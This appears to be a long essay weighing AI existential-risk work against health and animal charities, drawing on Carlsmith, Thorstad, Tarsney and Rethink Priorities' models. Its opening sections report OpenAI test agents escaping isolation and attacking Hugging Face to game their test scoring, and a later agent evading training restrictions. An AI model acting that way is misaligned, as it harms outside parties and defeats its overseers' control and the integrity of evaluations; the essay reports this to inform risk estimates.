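In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, AI agents belonging to OpenAI escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The safety groups METR and Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's invitation. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news report. Their main purpose was to find out how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

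People who were already worried see the attack on Hugging Face as the start of what they had predicted. Nobody told the agents to attack, and hundreds of them cooperated in doing it. OpenAI says it didn't conclude that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano as seeing a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

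A less alarming reading is also reasonable. OpenAI had set the agents a hacking task, so hacking was a much smaller departure from their instructions than it would have been for an assistant answering email. The agents were trying to score well, not to gain lasting power over people. The damage was far less than a trillion dollars, and investigators could later reconstruct what had happened from the agents' messages.

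How much the incident should change anyone's estimate depends on how much more likely it was if safe systems really are much harder to build than unsafe ones that are tempting to deploy. Someone who gives that premise 40%, as Carlsmith did, and thinks the incident was twice as likely if it is true should raise their estimate to 57%. Someone who thinks the incident was only 20% more likely should raise it to 44%. The smaller change is easy to defend, because careless testing could have produced the same result even if nobody had found alignment especially hard.

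The incident also exposed a gap in Carlsmith's list, which covers damage by deployed systems. OpenAI was still testing these agents when they harmed another company, so a total that covers only released products leaves out harm done during testing.

None of the large forecasting studies reflects the incident. The institute finished its survey of major AI risks a month before it happened, and AI Impacts collected its answers in 2024. The 2023 sceptics had said that demonstrations of power-seeking would change their views, but they had in mind systems that copy themselves or resist shutdown, which is more serious than cheating on a test.

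### Correction after a warning

Carlsmith's 35% chance of avoiding a trillion dollars of damage depends largely on people responding well to early warnings. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI says it paused part of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into outside organisations during tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic says it halted some cybersecurity tests and paused riskier kinds of training for several weeks.

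In September another OpenAI agent got round its restrictions during training. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said it would pause both the training of its most capable models and any use of them with tools. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its limits in internal tests.

Companies have responded better than Soares predicted when he imagined developers retraining such a system and carrying on. They gave up time and probably money after incidents far smaller than six hurricanes. But the August pause was short, and a similar failure followed within weeks of its end. A company can also fix the fault that caused one incident without fixing whatever made its systems look for faults. The evidence so far fits Carlsmith's view that leaders will react strongly to frightening behaviour, but it does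 not yet show that they will learn enough from it, as he hopes.

Whether the response lasts may depend on competition. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called in September for the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thought this was too little. According to SMARTmania, he believes the companies exaggerate how much they need to coordinate, since any of them could stop alone.

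Governments may also intervene. The institute's 2026 panel gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would block the first release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count towards the forecast because Anthropic had already released the models, but it shows that a government can act quickly. The panellists disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead to effective protection before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity.

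### Disempowerment and permanence

The last two premises have the least evidence. No AI system has taken control of a country. OpenAI regained control of its agents in July, but this is weak evidence about whether people could contain a system that can out-plan them. In the 2022 tournament, sceptics argued that killing everyone would be extremely hard, since millions of people live in remote places and humans would fight back. Others replied that there are many possible methods and an AI might need to succeed only once. The sceptics' argument is stronger against extinction than against disempowerment, because an AI could hold power over people without reaching every remote village.

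People inside the AI companies don't agree either. Palisade Research, a non-profit, interviewed 22 current and former employees of three leading companies and had published 12 of the interviews when SMARTmania reported on them. Irving put the chance of human extinction at about 50%, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. Palisade acknowledges that its sample over-represents safety teams. The interviewees know the systems well, but nobody has experience of AI systems overpowering humanity.

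For permanence there may never be evidence in time, since it depends on what an AI would do with power over centuries.

Suppose two readers both raise feasibility to 90% and incentives to 95%. The alarmed reader raises the alignment premise to 57% after the July attack, and leaves the chance of a trillion dollars of damage at 65% because they think the pauses prove nothing. The calmer reader leaves alignment at 40% and, encouraged by the pauses, lowers the chance of that damage to 45%. The table completes the calculation with each set of answers on disempowerment and permanence.

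| | Carlsmith's 40% and 95% | Superforecasters' 5% and 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Alarmed reader | 12.0% | 0.6% |
| Calmer reader | 5.8% | 0.3% |

The two readings of recent events differ by a factor of about two, and the two views of disempowerment and permanence by a factor of 19.

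## Whether the future is large enough, and open enough to influence

Two donors who both put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 5% can still disagree about what preventing it is worth. Preventing it gains one century if humanity destroys itself some other way a hundred years later, but ten thousand centuries if humanity lasts another million years. The higher the risk in later centuries, the less future there is to save. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that this is a problem for people who think both that existential risk is very high and that reducing it has astronomical value, far beyond anything a health charity could achieve.

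Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, his opponents' ethical assumptions that future lives count as much as present ones and that actions should be compared by their expected value.

### Why a higher risk need not raise the value

He starts with a simple model that he takes from Toby Ord. Every century of human life has the same value, v. Every century also carries the same risk of extinction, r, from all causes together. The chance of surviving one century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving two is (1 − r)², and so on, so the expected value of the future is

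v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

The future is worth four centuries of human life if existential risk is 20% a century, and 999 centuries if it is 0.1%.

Now suppose people remove a fraction f of this century's risk and leave later risks as they were. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. Survival brings this century, worth v, and the future after it, worth v(1 − r)/r, which together come to v/r. The gain is therefore

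f × r × v/r = f × v

Removing a tenth of the risk is worth a tenth of a century whether the risk is 20% or 2%. At 20%, the chance of survival rises by two percentage points, and survival is worth five centuries. At 2%, the chance rises by only 0.2 percentage points, but survival is worth 50 centuries.

In this model, removing all of this century's existential risk is worth at most one century of human life. With ten billion lives a century, removing a tenth of the risk is still worth a billion lives, so the result doesn't make prevention unimportant. The limit matters most for arguments that multiply a tiny effect by a vast future, because a grant that removes a trillionth of the risk saves only a hundredth of a life.

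Removing a tenth of a large risk may also be harder than removing a tenth of a small one. If the same spending lowers the risk by one percentage point whatever its starting level, it is less valuable when the risk is higher. It gains 0.05 centuries when the risk is 20% and 0.5 centuries when it is 2%.

Thorstad tries several ways to preserve the astronomical value of reducing existential risk. One is to assume that later centuries will be better or more populous than this one. The table shows the value of removing a tenth of this century's risk under that assumption, measured in centuries like the present one.

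| How the value of a century grows | Risk of 20% a century | Risk of 2% | Risk of 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| It stays the same | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| In proportion to time | 0.5 | 5 | 50 |
| With the square of time | 4.5 | 495 | 49,950 |

Growth helps far more when the risk is low, so it helps little if the risk is 20%. At that level, even removing a tenth of the risk from every future century at once is worth only about 0.56 centuries, and Thorstad considers it highly optimistic to assume that anyone could do this.

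### If the danger passes

The time of perils hypothesis does more than any other assumption to restore the value. It holds that existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity gets through the present period. The name comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined civilisations acquiring the power to destroy themselves before they had learned to control it.

Suppose the risk is 20% in this century and the next, and 0.1% in every century after that. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth raises the chance of surviving the century by two percentage points. People then have an 80% chance of surviving the second century, so the chance of reaching safety rises by 1.6 points. The safe future is worth 999 centuries, so the reduction is worth about 16 centuries, compared with a tenth of a century if the risk stayed at 20% in every century.

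The gain depends on how long the danger lasts and how far the risk falls, as the next table shows for a 20% risk during the dangerous period.

| Risk per century afterwards | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

If the risk of extinction stays at 20% per century for fifty centuries, humanity has about a one in 70,000 chance of surviving them, so a safe future afterward adds little expected value. Thorstad compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. Spending heavily on survival makes sense if the danger lasts a weekend, but if it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and would do better to enjoy the time left.

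A short time of perils also makes the level of risk matter again. If two dangerous centuries are followed by a 0.1% risk, raising the risk in the dangerous period from 5% to 20% more than triples the value of reducing it by a tenth. Muñoz Morán's *Technical Report* extends the model to more complicated patterns of risk and to efforts whose effects vary in duration.

### Whether AI could bring safety

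Thorstad examines three reasons to expect such a fall in risk and finds each too weak. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but they say little about how that would cut the risk by so much. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that richer societies will spend more on safety, because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. Thorstad thinks this is one of the best arguments available, but Aschenbrenner's model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas most of the risk that worries pessimists comes from new technology. His result also assumes that societies allocate their resources optimally. Others hope to spread people across several planets, which would protect them from asteroids, but a colony on Mars would do little to stop a superintelligence that had taken over Earth.

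He sets aside the argument that matters most here, that AI itself could end the danger. When he first presented the case, in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), he limited his conclusion to arguments that do not appeal to AI. In the later paper, he mentions Nick Bostrom's idea that AI might put civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage existential risks, but says the question is too complicated to settle there.

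The argument for such a drop is that superintelligence may be a danger people face only once. If the first very powerful systems are safe, people could use them to stop anyone from building unsafe ones, and to detect new diseases or prevent wars. Keeping risk low for thousands of centuries also requires each generation to spend resources on safety that mostly benefits later ones, and no generation can punish its successors for neglecting it. An AI system that lasted for centuries might solve this problem by holding every generation to the same rules.

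A long future would require more than surviving the arrival of AI. Ord put the total existential risk this century at one in six and the part from AI at one in ten, which leaves about 7% from everything else. If that 7% risk recurred every century, the future after AI would last only about 14 centuries on average. For it to last much longer, AI would have to make people much safer from other dangers too. It might instead make those dangers worse, because it would speed up the invention of new technology, which pessimists blame for the present risk. Giving one system enough power to prevent every catastrophe could also make a mistake or a tyranny permanent, which would itself be an existential catastrophe. If power stayed divided, nobody could guarantee that every government and company would remain careful.

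AI is a more plausible cause of a very large fall in risk than wisdom, wealth or space travel, because it could act on many dangers at once and keep doing so. This supports giving the time of perils hypothesis some credence, but it is far from enough to assume the hypothesis is true.

### Later centuries and other dangers

Thorstad applies the same reasoning to published estimates in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023). The journal *Ethics* published a version in 2024 as *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*.

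The first mistake is to treat a change in cumulative risk, the chance of catastrophe at any time over a long period, as a change in this century's risk. Bostrom imagined a billion people living on Earth for another billion years, or 10<sup>16</sup> lives in total. He calculated that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least a hundred million lives. This is true only if the reduction raises humanity's chance of surviving the entire billion years by that amount. For even a one in 100 million chance of surviving that long, humanity would need to keep the risk below about two in a million in every century. That is roughly a hundred thousand times lower than the 20% many pessimists estimate for this century. Bostrom's seemingly tiny reduction would therefore require an unprecedented improvement, most of it in centuries that nobody alive can control.

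The second mistake is to ignore background risk, the dangers that remain after someone reduces one of them. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the value of spending $250 billion to remove 1% of the risk of extinction from biological threats. They assumed that ten billion people would otherwise live on Earth for a million years. Thorstad recalculated their results with a total existential risk of 20% a century, then again assuming that the money reduces only this century's biological risk. The table gives the most favourable result from each of their three ways of estimating the threat.

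| Biological extinction risk per century | Original cost per year of life | With background risk | Also counting only this century's reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $0.13 | $50 | $250 |
| 0.014% | $18 | $7,100 | $35,000 |
| 0.008% | $31 | $12,500 | $60,000 |

The best health charities save a year of life for about $100. All three original figures are better than that, but none of the figures in the last column is.

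The same correction applies to Greaves and MacAskill's lowest estimate for AI. That estimate assumes that $1 billion removes a hundredth of a 0.1% risk, and that humanity lasts a million years if it avoids the AI catastrophe. The first row of the table shows their own result.

| Total existential risk per century | Lives saved by $100 of AI work | Compared with malaria nets |
|---|---|---|
| None after this century | 100 | 4,000 times as many |
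| 0.1% | 10 | 400 times |
| 1% | 1 | 40 times |
| 20% | 0.05 | Twice as many |

AI work still comes out ahead in every row, but at 20% a modest error in the estimate of what $1 billion achieves would reverse the ranking. AI's share of the total risk also matters. If AI accounts for 5 of the 20 percentage points instead of 0.1, removing a hundredth of its risk saves 50 times as many lives. Carlsmith's probabilities therefore still matter given Thorstad's result, since a higher risk from AI strengthens the case for AI work even though a higher risk from everything that comes later weakens it.

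### How many people there will be

The third mistake is to assume the population will stay near the largest number the planet could support. William MacAskill asks readers to picture every ten billion people as one stick figure. If the population stays at ten billion for another 500 million years, five million stick figures are still to come.

Most demographic projections have the world's population peaking by 2100 at no more than 11 or 12 billion and then shrinking. Women had more than five children on average in 1965 and now have about 2.3. In 2022 the figure was 1.8 in the United States and 1.1 in South Korea. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears calculated that if the global average settled at 1.66, only 20 to 30 billion more people would ever be born.

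If there are 30 billion future lives, the $100 of AI work that Greaves and MacAskill consider would save 0.03 lives, about as many as $100 spent on malaria nets. A smaller future would also make other priorities look better by comparison. If the future population will be small because people have few children, raising the birth rate might add more lives than preventing extinction. According to work that Thorstad cites, a major war or famine in the coming decades could reduce the number of future people by a hundredth to a tenth as much as extinction would.

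Some people expect groups with large families to make up a growing share of the population and reverse the fall in birth rates. Thorstad replies that birth rates are falling quickly in those groups too, and that children don't reliably copy their parents' family size. Washing machines, fertility treatment and shorter working hours haven't stopped the fall.

This is good evidence against assuming a permanent population of ten billion. It is much weaker evidence that only 30 billion people remain to be born, since the projection assumes that present habits will last two thousand years. AI could make the projection irrelevant. If conscious digital minds are possible, people or other AI systems could copy them cheaply and program them to want to expand. But then most of the value at stake would lie in the lives of digital minds, and a donor might have to put their safety and welfare ahead of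 humanity's. Thorstad leaves readers to decide what follows from this.

### How long a difference lasts

An effort that saves humanity may eventually stop making a difference. Tarsney (2023), in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, models this with events that cancel an action's effect. Another catastrophe might destroy the civilisation that the action saved. Or, if humanity had died out, another intelligent species might have evolved on Earth or arrived from elsewhere and taken its place. He assumes that, starting a thousand years after the action, the chance of such an event is the same each year.

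Tarsney then compares two ways to spend $1 million. Vitamin A supplements would save about 333 people, or 10,000 years of healthy life. The same money would pay ten people to work on existential risk for a year, which is two trillionths of all the work humanity will do in the next thousand years. He assumes that this raises the chance of surviving those thousand years by two in a hundred trillion. He chose most of his figures to be unfavourable to work on the far future, to test whether the case for it would still hold.

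If people eventually settle other stars, spreading at a tenth of the speed of light, work on existential risk does more good as long as the yearly chance of an event that cancels its effect is below 0.000135. At that rate, the effect lasts about 7,400 years on average. If people stay on Earth, the yearly chance must be below 0.000000012, according to Thornley's *Summary* of the paper, so the effect would have to last about 83 million years on average. Tarsney thinks the first condition is plausibly met, but the second probably isn't.

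The condition for staying on Earth comes from a short calculation. Tarsney values a year of human civilisation at 6 billion years of healthy life, so the expected gain is

chance of survival gained × 6 billion ÷ yearly chance of a cancelling event

and this has to exceed 10,000. Greaves and MacAskill's figures imply that $1 million raises the chance of surviving this century by one in 100 million, which is 500,000 times Tarsney's figure. If that gain lasted through the first thousand years, the work would come out ahead as long as the yearly chance was below 0.6%, or about 45% a century. How fast influence fades therefore matters much less to someone who thinks that money can do a lot to reduce the risk.

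Thorstad objects that Tarsney's settlers spread too quickly, since a new colony has plenty of room and little reason to send out ships. If each colony waits a thousand years before settling another star five light-years away, the highest acceptable risk falls from 1.34% a century to 0.145%. Even this slower scenario is optimistic by most standards, because it assumes that people will one day settle other stars.

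### Whether the future will be good

Survival also has to lead to a future with more good in it than bad. Philosophers say we are clueless about an action's long-run effects when any view on whether they are good or bad overall would be arbitrary. For example, a careless driver might run over the future founder of a world government or her chief opponent, and that government might itself have been bad.

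In *Axiological Cluelessness*, a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, Kruus (2025) argues that if nobody has any information about the far future, its expected value is zero, because a very good future is no more likely than an equally bad one. Forecasts get worse quickly with time. In Philip Tetlock's research, the accuracy of experts' political predictions fell towards chance within five years, and some demographers advise against forecasting population more than about 30 years ahead. Estimates of the future's value assume that people's lives will be good on average for up to ten billion years.

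Kruus recalculated Millett and Snyder-Beattie's estimates counting only the 8 billion people now alive, who would each lose 50 years of life. Nearly all of the results were above the $100 that a health charity needs to save a year of life, but one was lower, at about $32. But these figures assume that 99% of the biological risk is removed, whereas Kruus describes a reduction of 1%. With a 1% reduction, the lowest estimate is about $3,100, so none is lower than the health charities' $100.

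That result assumes that spending $250 billion reduces a fairly small risk by 1%. If $1 billion removes 1% of Carlsmith's 5% risk, saving a year of life costs $5, even if the far future counts for nothing. With Greaves and MacAskill's figures, it costs $250. Someone who knows nothing about the future could therefore rank AI work above or below the health charities, depending again on the size of the risk and the cost of reducing it.

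To say that we know nothing about the future is also a strong claim. Tarsney points out that Tetlock's experts stayed well above chance even as their accuracy fell. People also try to make their own lives good, and few seem to wish they had never been born. Kruus answers that this may not hold for digital minds or animals, and that many wild and farmed animals probably experience more suffering than enjoyment. These objections are serious, but they are reasons to think the future might be bad, so they don't fit well with having no information about it.

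If someone thinks a good future is even slightly more likely than a bad one, the size of the future matters again. Suppose that it will contain 10<sup>18</sup> lives, all good or all bad, and that the chance of a good future is 50.01%. The possible bad futures cancel nearly all the expected value of the good ones, but the remainder is still worth 200 trillion good lives. If the future will contain only 30 billion lives, its expected value can't be astronomical, even if a good future is certain.

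Doubt about the future's value also affects which catastrophes are worth preventing. Thorstad models every existential catastrophe as extinction, but a misaligned AI might keep a large population alive in terrible conditions. Kruus's conclusion excludes work to prevent futures of vast suffering. A donor who doubts that the future will be good could still want to prevent the worst futures.

### A small chance of a long future

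Donors can give weight to several models instead of choosing one. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, which rejects Thorstad's conclusion, cites an estimate that the future could contain 10<sup>52</sup> people. If the future could be that large, even a small credence in reaching it can outweigh everything else in the calculation.

The effect is still strong with much more modest numbers. Suppose a donor is 90% sure that the risk will stay at 20% a century, and gives the other 10% to the time of perils hypothesis, in which two dangerous centuries are followed by a risk of 0.1% a century. With Greaves and MacAskill's other figures, $100 of AI work saves 0.05 lives in the first case and eight in the second. The weighted average is 0.85 lives, or 34 times as many as malaria nets save for the same money. With only a 1% credence in the time of perils, AI work still saves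 about five times as many.

A donor who relies on this needs a reason for choosing 10% or 1%. One reason is that AI could make people safer, though it is hard to say whether that possibility deserves 10% or 0.1%. At 0.1%, the advantage over malaria nets shrinks to just over twofold.

By the same reasoning, Tarsney calculates that the $1 million spent on existential risk does over a hundred billion times as much expected good as the health programme. But that result depends on a combination of events with a probability of about one in a trillion. He assumes a one in a thousand chance that people settle the stars and, if they do, a one in a thousand chance that events that would cancel the spending's effect have a yearly probability of no more than one in a million. He also assumes a one in a million chance that people capture most of the energy of each star and use it to support 10<sup>25</sup>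 lives. An anonymous reviewer told Tarsney that the probability of the most extreme scenario might be as low as 10<sup>-1000</sup>. Tarsney thought this overconfident but couldn't prove it wrong.

Tarsney concludes that the case for putting the far future first is robust for someone willing to act on such tiny probabilities. For someone who isn't, he thinks it is borderline. This is less of a problem for a donor with a 10% credence in a safe future of a thousand centuries, because 10% is not tiny. The donor's multiple is much smaller, but it may be enough to decide between AI work and malaria nets.

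The case for reducing existential risk that counts only people now alive does not depend on these assumptions about the far future. Thorstad accepts that some work on existential risk may be cost-effective enough to justify by its benefits to those people, and says his arguments do little to challenge that case.

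## Which assumptions change the ranking in an explicit model

Two donors can agree about the size of the risk and the length of the future but rank causes differently, because one dislikes low probabilities of success or gives more weight to animal welfare. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that covers global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risks, builds models that include such attitudes as inputs, along with the usual estimates of cost and probability. It published a series of reports in 2023, and in 2026 it launched a model that now determines where some donors' money goes. Changing the inputs one at a time shows which matter most to AI's rank.

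### Three ways to dislike risk

The 2023 CURVE series (short for "Causes and Uncertainty: Rethinking Value in Expectation") examines the common claims that donors should choose whatever has the highest expected value and that this rule puts existential risk ahead of every other cause. Bob Fischer and Hayley Clatterbuck doubt both claims in the series introduction, Rethink Priorities' *Causes and uncertainty*.

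Part of the doubt about the ranking comes from ethics. Contractualism, for example, holds that morality is about what people can justify to those their actions affect. One of the CURVE reports argues that this theory favours the most reliable global health work over existential risk work, even if existential risk work has a higher expected value.

The rest comes from three kinds of risk aversion. Someone who wants to avoid the worst outcomes gives extra weight to bad states of the world, such as extinction. One formal version squares the probability of a better outcome, so that a 10% chance counts as 1%. Someone who wants to avoid making no difference dislikes spending money that achieves nothing or does harm, however the world turns out. Someone who wants to avoid unknown odds prefers bets whose probabilities rest on good evidence.

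These attitudes can conflict. A donor who fears extinction above all has a reason to fund AI safety, but a donor who fears wasting money has a reason not to, since any one grant will probably not prevent a catastrophe.

### Twelve imaginary projects

In a CURVE report for Rethink Priorities, Laura Duffy asked whether existential risk work would rank first even if nothing mattered beyond the next 120 to 180 years, roughly the lifetimes of her grandchildren and great-great-grandchildren. She invented twelve projects that each cost $100 million. They differ in their chance of having any effect, the chance that the effect is good, the harm they do if they backfire and the risk they remove if they succeed. The projects cover existential risk in general, so the results apply to AI only if AI projects have similar odds.

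In Duffy's model, spending $1 billion on reducing existential risk does about ten times as much good as spending it on malaria nets if it lowers the risk by 1.5 basis points (0.015 percentage points). For someone who accepts Carlsmith's 5% estimate of the risk from AI, that means removing 0.3% of that risk. The break-even point with malaria nets is somewhere between 0.15 and 0.3 basis points, or 0.03% to 0.06% of a 5% risk. The simpler break-even formula gave nearly the same answer, one part in 2,000 (0.05%).

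Campaigns for cage-free eggs are harder to beat than malaria nets. They do about four times as much good as nets even if a hen's capacity for welfare is only 1% to 4% of a human's. With Rethink Priorities' own estimate, which averages 29%, they do about 59 times as much. That is more than all but three of the twelve projects, and Duffy considered those three implausible.

The next table shows the cost-effectiveness of three of Duffy's projects under each kind of risk aversion. The first two have almost the same expected effect on existential risk. Both have a 90% chance of making some difference, but if they do, the first has a 10% chance of making things worse and the second a 45% chance. The third has only a 20% chance of making any difference, and if it does, a 45% chance of making things worse. The figures are in years of healthy life per $1,000, adjusted for risk. Those outside the first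 column are approximate because Duffy published them as rounded powers of ten.

| | No risk aversion | Avoiding the worst | Avoiding no difference | Avoiding unknown odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable project | 188 | 25 | 30 | 125 |
| Project that often backfires | 200 | 25 | −40 | 40 |
| Long shot that often backfires | 47 | 5 | −13 | −25 |
| Malaria nets | 19 | 20 | 16 | 16 |
| Cage-free campaigns, low weight on hens | 73 | 80 | 50 | 40 |
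| Cage-free campaigns, higher weight | 1,132 | 1,250 | 630 | 630 |

Aversion to making no difference changes the ranking most. Even a low level of this aversion makes the second project worse than doing nothing, although its expected benefit is slightly higher than the first project's. The first project still does about twice as much good as malaria nets in the version shown here, but only about a tenth as much in Duffy's other version. Aversion to unknown odds counts less against projects that are likely to have some effect, because it credits them with lowering the probability of a catastrophe whether or not the catastrophe would have happened.

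The effect of aversion to the worst outcomes is less clear. Duffy writes that it raises the value of existential risk work relative to other causes, and Fischer and Clatterbuck agree. But in her summary table, a moderate level of this aversion reduces the reliable existential risk project from about ten times as good as malaria nets to about the same.

Some assumptions favour existential risk work. In the model, every project has a positive expected effect before any adjustment for risk, and a project that backfires does no more harm than the good it would have done by succeeding. Duffy also describes the assumed chances that $100 million has some effect as fairly high. Other assumptions, such as the near absence of harm from animal and health programmes, favour the alternatives.

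Another CURVE report used trials in development economics to measure how quickly forecasts become less certain over 1 to 20 years. It concluded that donors should give less weight to estimates of effects further in the future.

### A score for every fund

CURVE compared hypothetical projects, whereas the Cross-Cause Fund, which Rethink Priorities launched in 2026, divides donations between eight real funds. Three help animals and two work on global health, including one that GiveWell runs. The other three work on catastrophic risks. Sentinel Bio covers biosecurity, and two funds at the grant-maker Longview Philanthropy cover nuclear weapons and AI.

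The model behind it scores each fund under a worldview, a bundle of moral and empirical assumptions from which a ranking of causes follows. For each kind of benefit,

score = moral weight × the sum over time periods of (benefit in that period × weight on that period)

and a fund's total is the sum of these scores. Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* explains the rule with examples that use data from March 2026 and an earlier version of the model. The worldview in its first example gives a year of human life a moral weight of 1 and animals a weight of 0. It gives full weight to benefits in the next five years, less to each later period, and 0.10 to everything more than 500 years away.

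| Time from now | Life-saving benefit of GiveWell's fund | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 years | 11,706 | 1.00 | 11,706 |
| 5–10 years | 910 | 0.95 | 865 |
| 10–20 years | 325 | 0.85 | 276 |
| 20–100 years | 65 | 0.70 | 46 |
| After 100 years | 0 | 0.50, then 0.10 | 0 |

These come to about 12,900. Preventing disability and raising incomes bring GiveWell's total to 20,024.

The catastrophic-risk funds get nearly all their score from the last period. If people avoid extinction, the model counts the lives of every later generation, which puts the benefit at around 10<sup>32</sup> years of life. Even at a weight of 0.10, the score is still around 10<sup>31</sup>.

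In this first example, the donor is also risk-neutral and has $10 million. All of it goes to Sentinel Bio, which scores 1.12 × 10<sup>31</sup>. The nuclear fund scores slightly less, at 1.11 × 10<sup>31</sup>, and the AI fund scores about a tenth as much, at 1.10 × 10<sup>30</sup>.

This is surprising because a risk-neutral donor who cares about the far future is the kind most likely to put AI first. The walkthrough doesn't explain the AI fund's low score. A fund's score depends on both the size of the risk and how much the fund's grants reduce it, so the low score doesn't necessarily mean that AI is less dangerous than nuclear weapons in the model.

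The second example keeps the same worldview and raises the budget to $100 million. The model allocates $10 million at a time and lowers a fund's score as it receives more, since the best grants usually come first. Sentinel Bio gets $60 million, the nuclear fund gets $40 million, and the AI fund still gets nothing.

The gap between GiveWell and the catastrophic-risk funds is so wide that the exact weight on the far future hardly matters. For GiveWell to overtake Sentinel Bio, the weight would have to fall from 0.10 to below about 2 × 10<sup>−28</sup>, so in practice only a donor who sets it to zero gets a different answer. Duffy confirmed to a commenter that the results can be very sensitive to the choice between zero and any other number. To reduce this sensitivity, the fund's own split combined 14 worldviews at launch. Five of them, which together held 30% of the credence, ignored everything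 more than 100 years away.

### Why the AI score turns negative

The third example changes only the attitude to risk. The model simulates each fund's results many times and ranks those results from worst to best. A risk-neutral donor takes a plain average. A donor who distrusts optimistic scenarios gives full weight to results up to the 97.5th percentile and rapidly less above it. A result at the 99th percentile gets 1% of the normal weight, falling to zero by the 99.9th percentile.

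| Fund | Risk-neutral score | Score with less weight on the best results |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel Bio | 1.12 × 10<sup>31</sup> | −5.18 × 10<sup>29</sup> |
| Nuclear | 1.11 × 10<sup>31</sup> | −5.21 × 10<sup>29</sup> |
| AI | 1.10 × 10<sup>30</sup> | −2.71 × 10<sup>31</sup> |
| GiveWell | 20,024 | 19,796 |
| Lead exposure | 18,689 | 16,994 |

All $10 million now goes to GiveWell. Leaving out its best results lowers its score by only about 1%, because they aren't far from its typical results.

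An average can change sign when a few extreme results are left out. Suppose a fund has 100 equally likely results. Two save 1,000 lives each, three backfire and cause 100 deaths each, and the other 95 do nothing. On average, the fund saves 17 lives. Without the two best results, it causes an average of about three deaths.

According to the walkthrough, the model treats the most likely outcome as slightly harmful. But a fund can score below zero even if it will most likely do nothing. The made-up fund does, because the rule removes its rare successes and keeps its rare failures. Removing the three failures as well would bring its average to zero. One commenter on the launch announcement described a rule that discounts extreme results in both directions, which a donor who distrusts extreme estimates might prefer.

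Comparing each catastrophic-risk fund's two scores also gives a rough estimate of its expected good and harm in the model. The next table lists these estimates in units of 10<sup>30</sup>.

| Fund | What the best results add | What all other results add | Risk-neutral total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel Bio | +11.7 | −0.5 | +11.2 |
| Nuclear | +11.6 | −0.5 | +11.1 |
| AI | +27.6 | −26.5 | +1.1 |

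The AI fund has more than twice the upside of the other two, but also about fifty times the downside. Its low risk-neutral score is the small difference between two very large numbers. If its best results were 4% less valuable, even a risk-neutral donor would give it a negative score, and if they were 37% more valuable, it would overtake Sentinel Bio. Estimates of how much good an AI grant might do are unlikely to be accurate even to within 37%, so the AI fund's third place in the first example is weak evidence against AI work.

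Because AI grants might do harm, a higher risk of catastrophe doesn't necessarily raise their score. If AI is twice as dangerous, both the good and the harm that the grants might do are doubled. The AI fund's risk-neutral score then rises to 2.2, still only a fifth of Sentinel Bio's, while its score for the donor who distrusts the best results becomes twice as negative. Evidence that AI grants rarely backfire would do far more to change that donor's mind than evidence that AI is dangerous.

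### If AI makes other work pointless

At launch, the model also applied a fixed discount, 40% by default, to the scores of all non-AI funds, in case AI undoes or overtakes other charitable work. A commenter was sceptical of giving so much to ordinary animal welfare projects when AI might transform the world. Marcus Davis, the chief executive of Rethink Priorities, replied that raising the discount to 90% gives AI little more money. The share for catastrophic risks as a whole even falls, probably because the discount also applies to biosecurity and nuclear work.

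The walkthrough's figures may explain why the AI fund can still rank below others when the discount rises from 40% to 90%, even though this divides every other fund's score by six. For the risk-neutral donor in the first example, a 90% discount lowers Sentinel Bio's score to 1.12 × 10<sup>30</sup>, still just above the AI fund's 1.10 × 10<sup>30</sup>. For the donor who distrusts the best results, GiveWell's score falls to about 2,000, but the AI fund's score is negative because this donor thinks the fund does harm. Davis gave a similar explanation, that people still need a certain attitude to risk before they will bet on long shots.

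The 40% figure had little research behind it. Davis said he had informally asked several people who work on AI or on comparing causes, including some at AI companies, and combined their answers with his own judgement. He hoped to replace it with a figure from a formal survey or an expert panel. The figure also combined two effects, since AI could make a project less effective or make it less likely to have any effect at all. Davis suspected that separating these effects mattered more than the exact number.

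Rethink Priorities has since replaced the single discount with a separate multiplier for each fund (*Methodology*). A multiplier below 1 means AI will probably make the fund's work less cost-effective, and one above 1 means the opposite, for instance because AI speeds up research. The model now handles extinction separately. Separate multipliers fit the arguments better than a single discount because AI might, for example, make some malaria research unnecessary while making protection against engineered viruses more urgent.

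### Where the money goes

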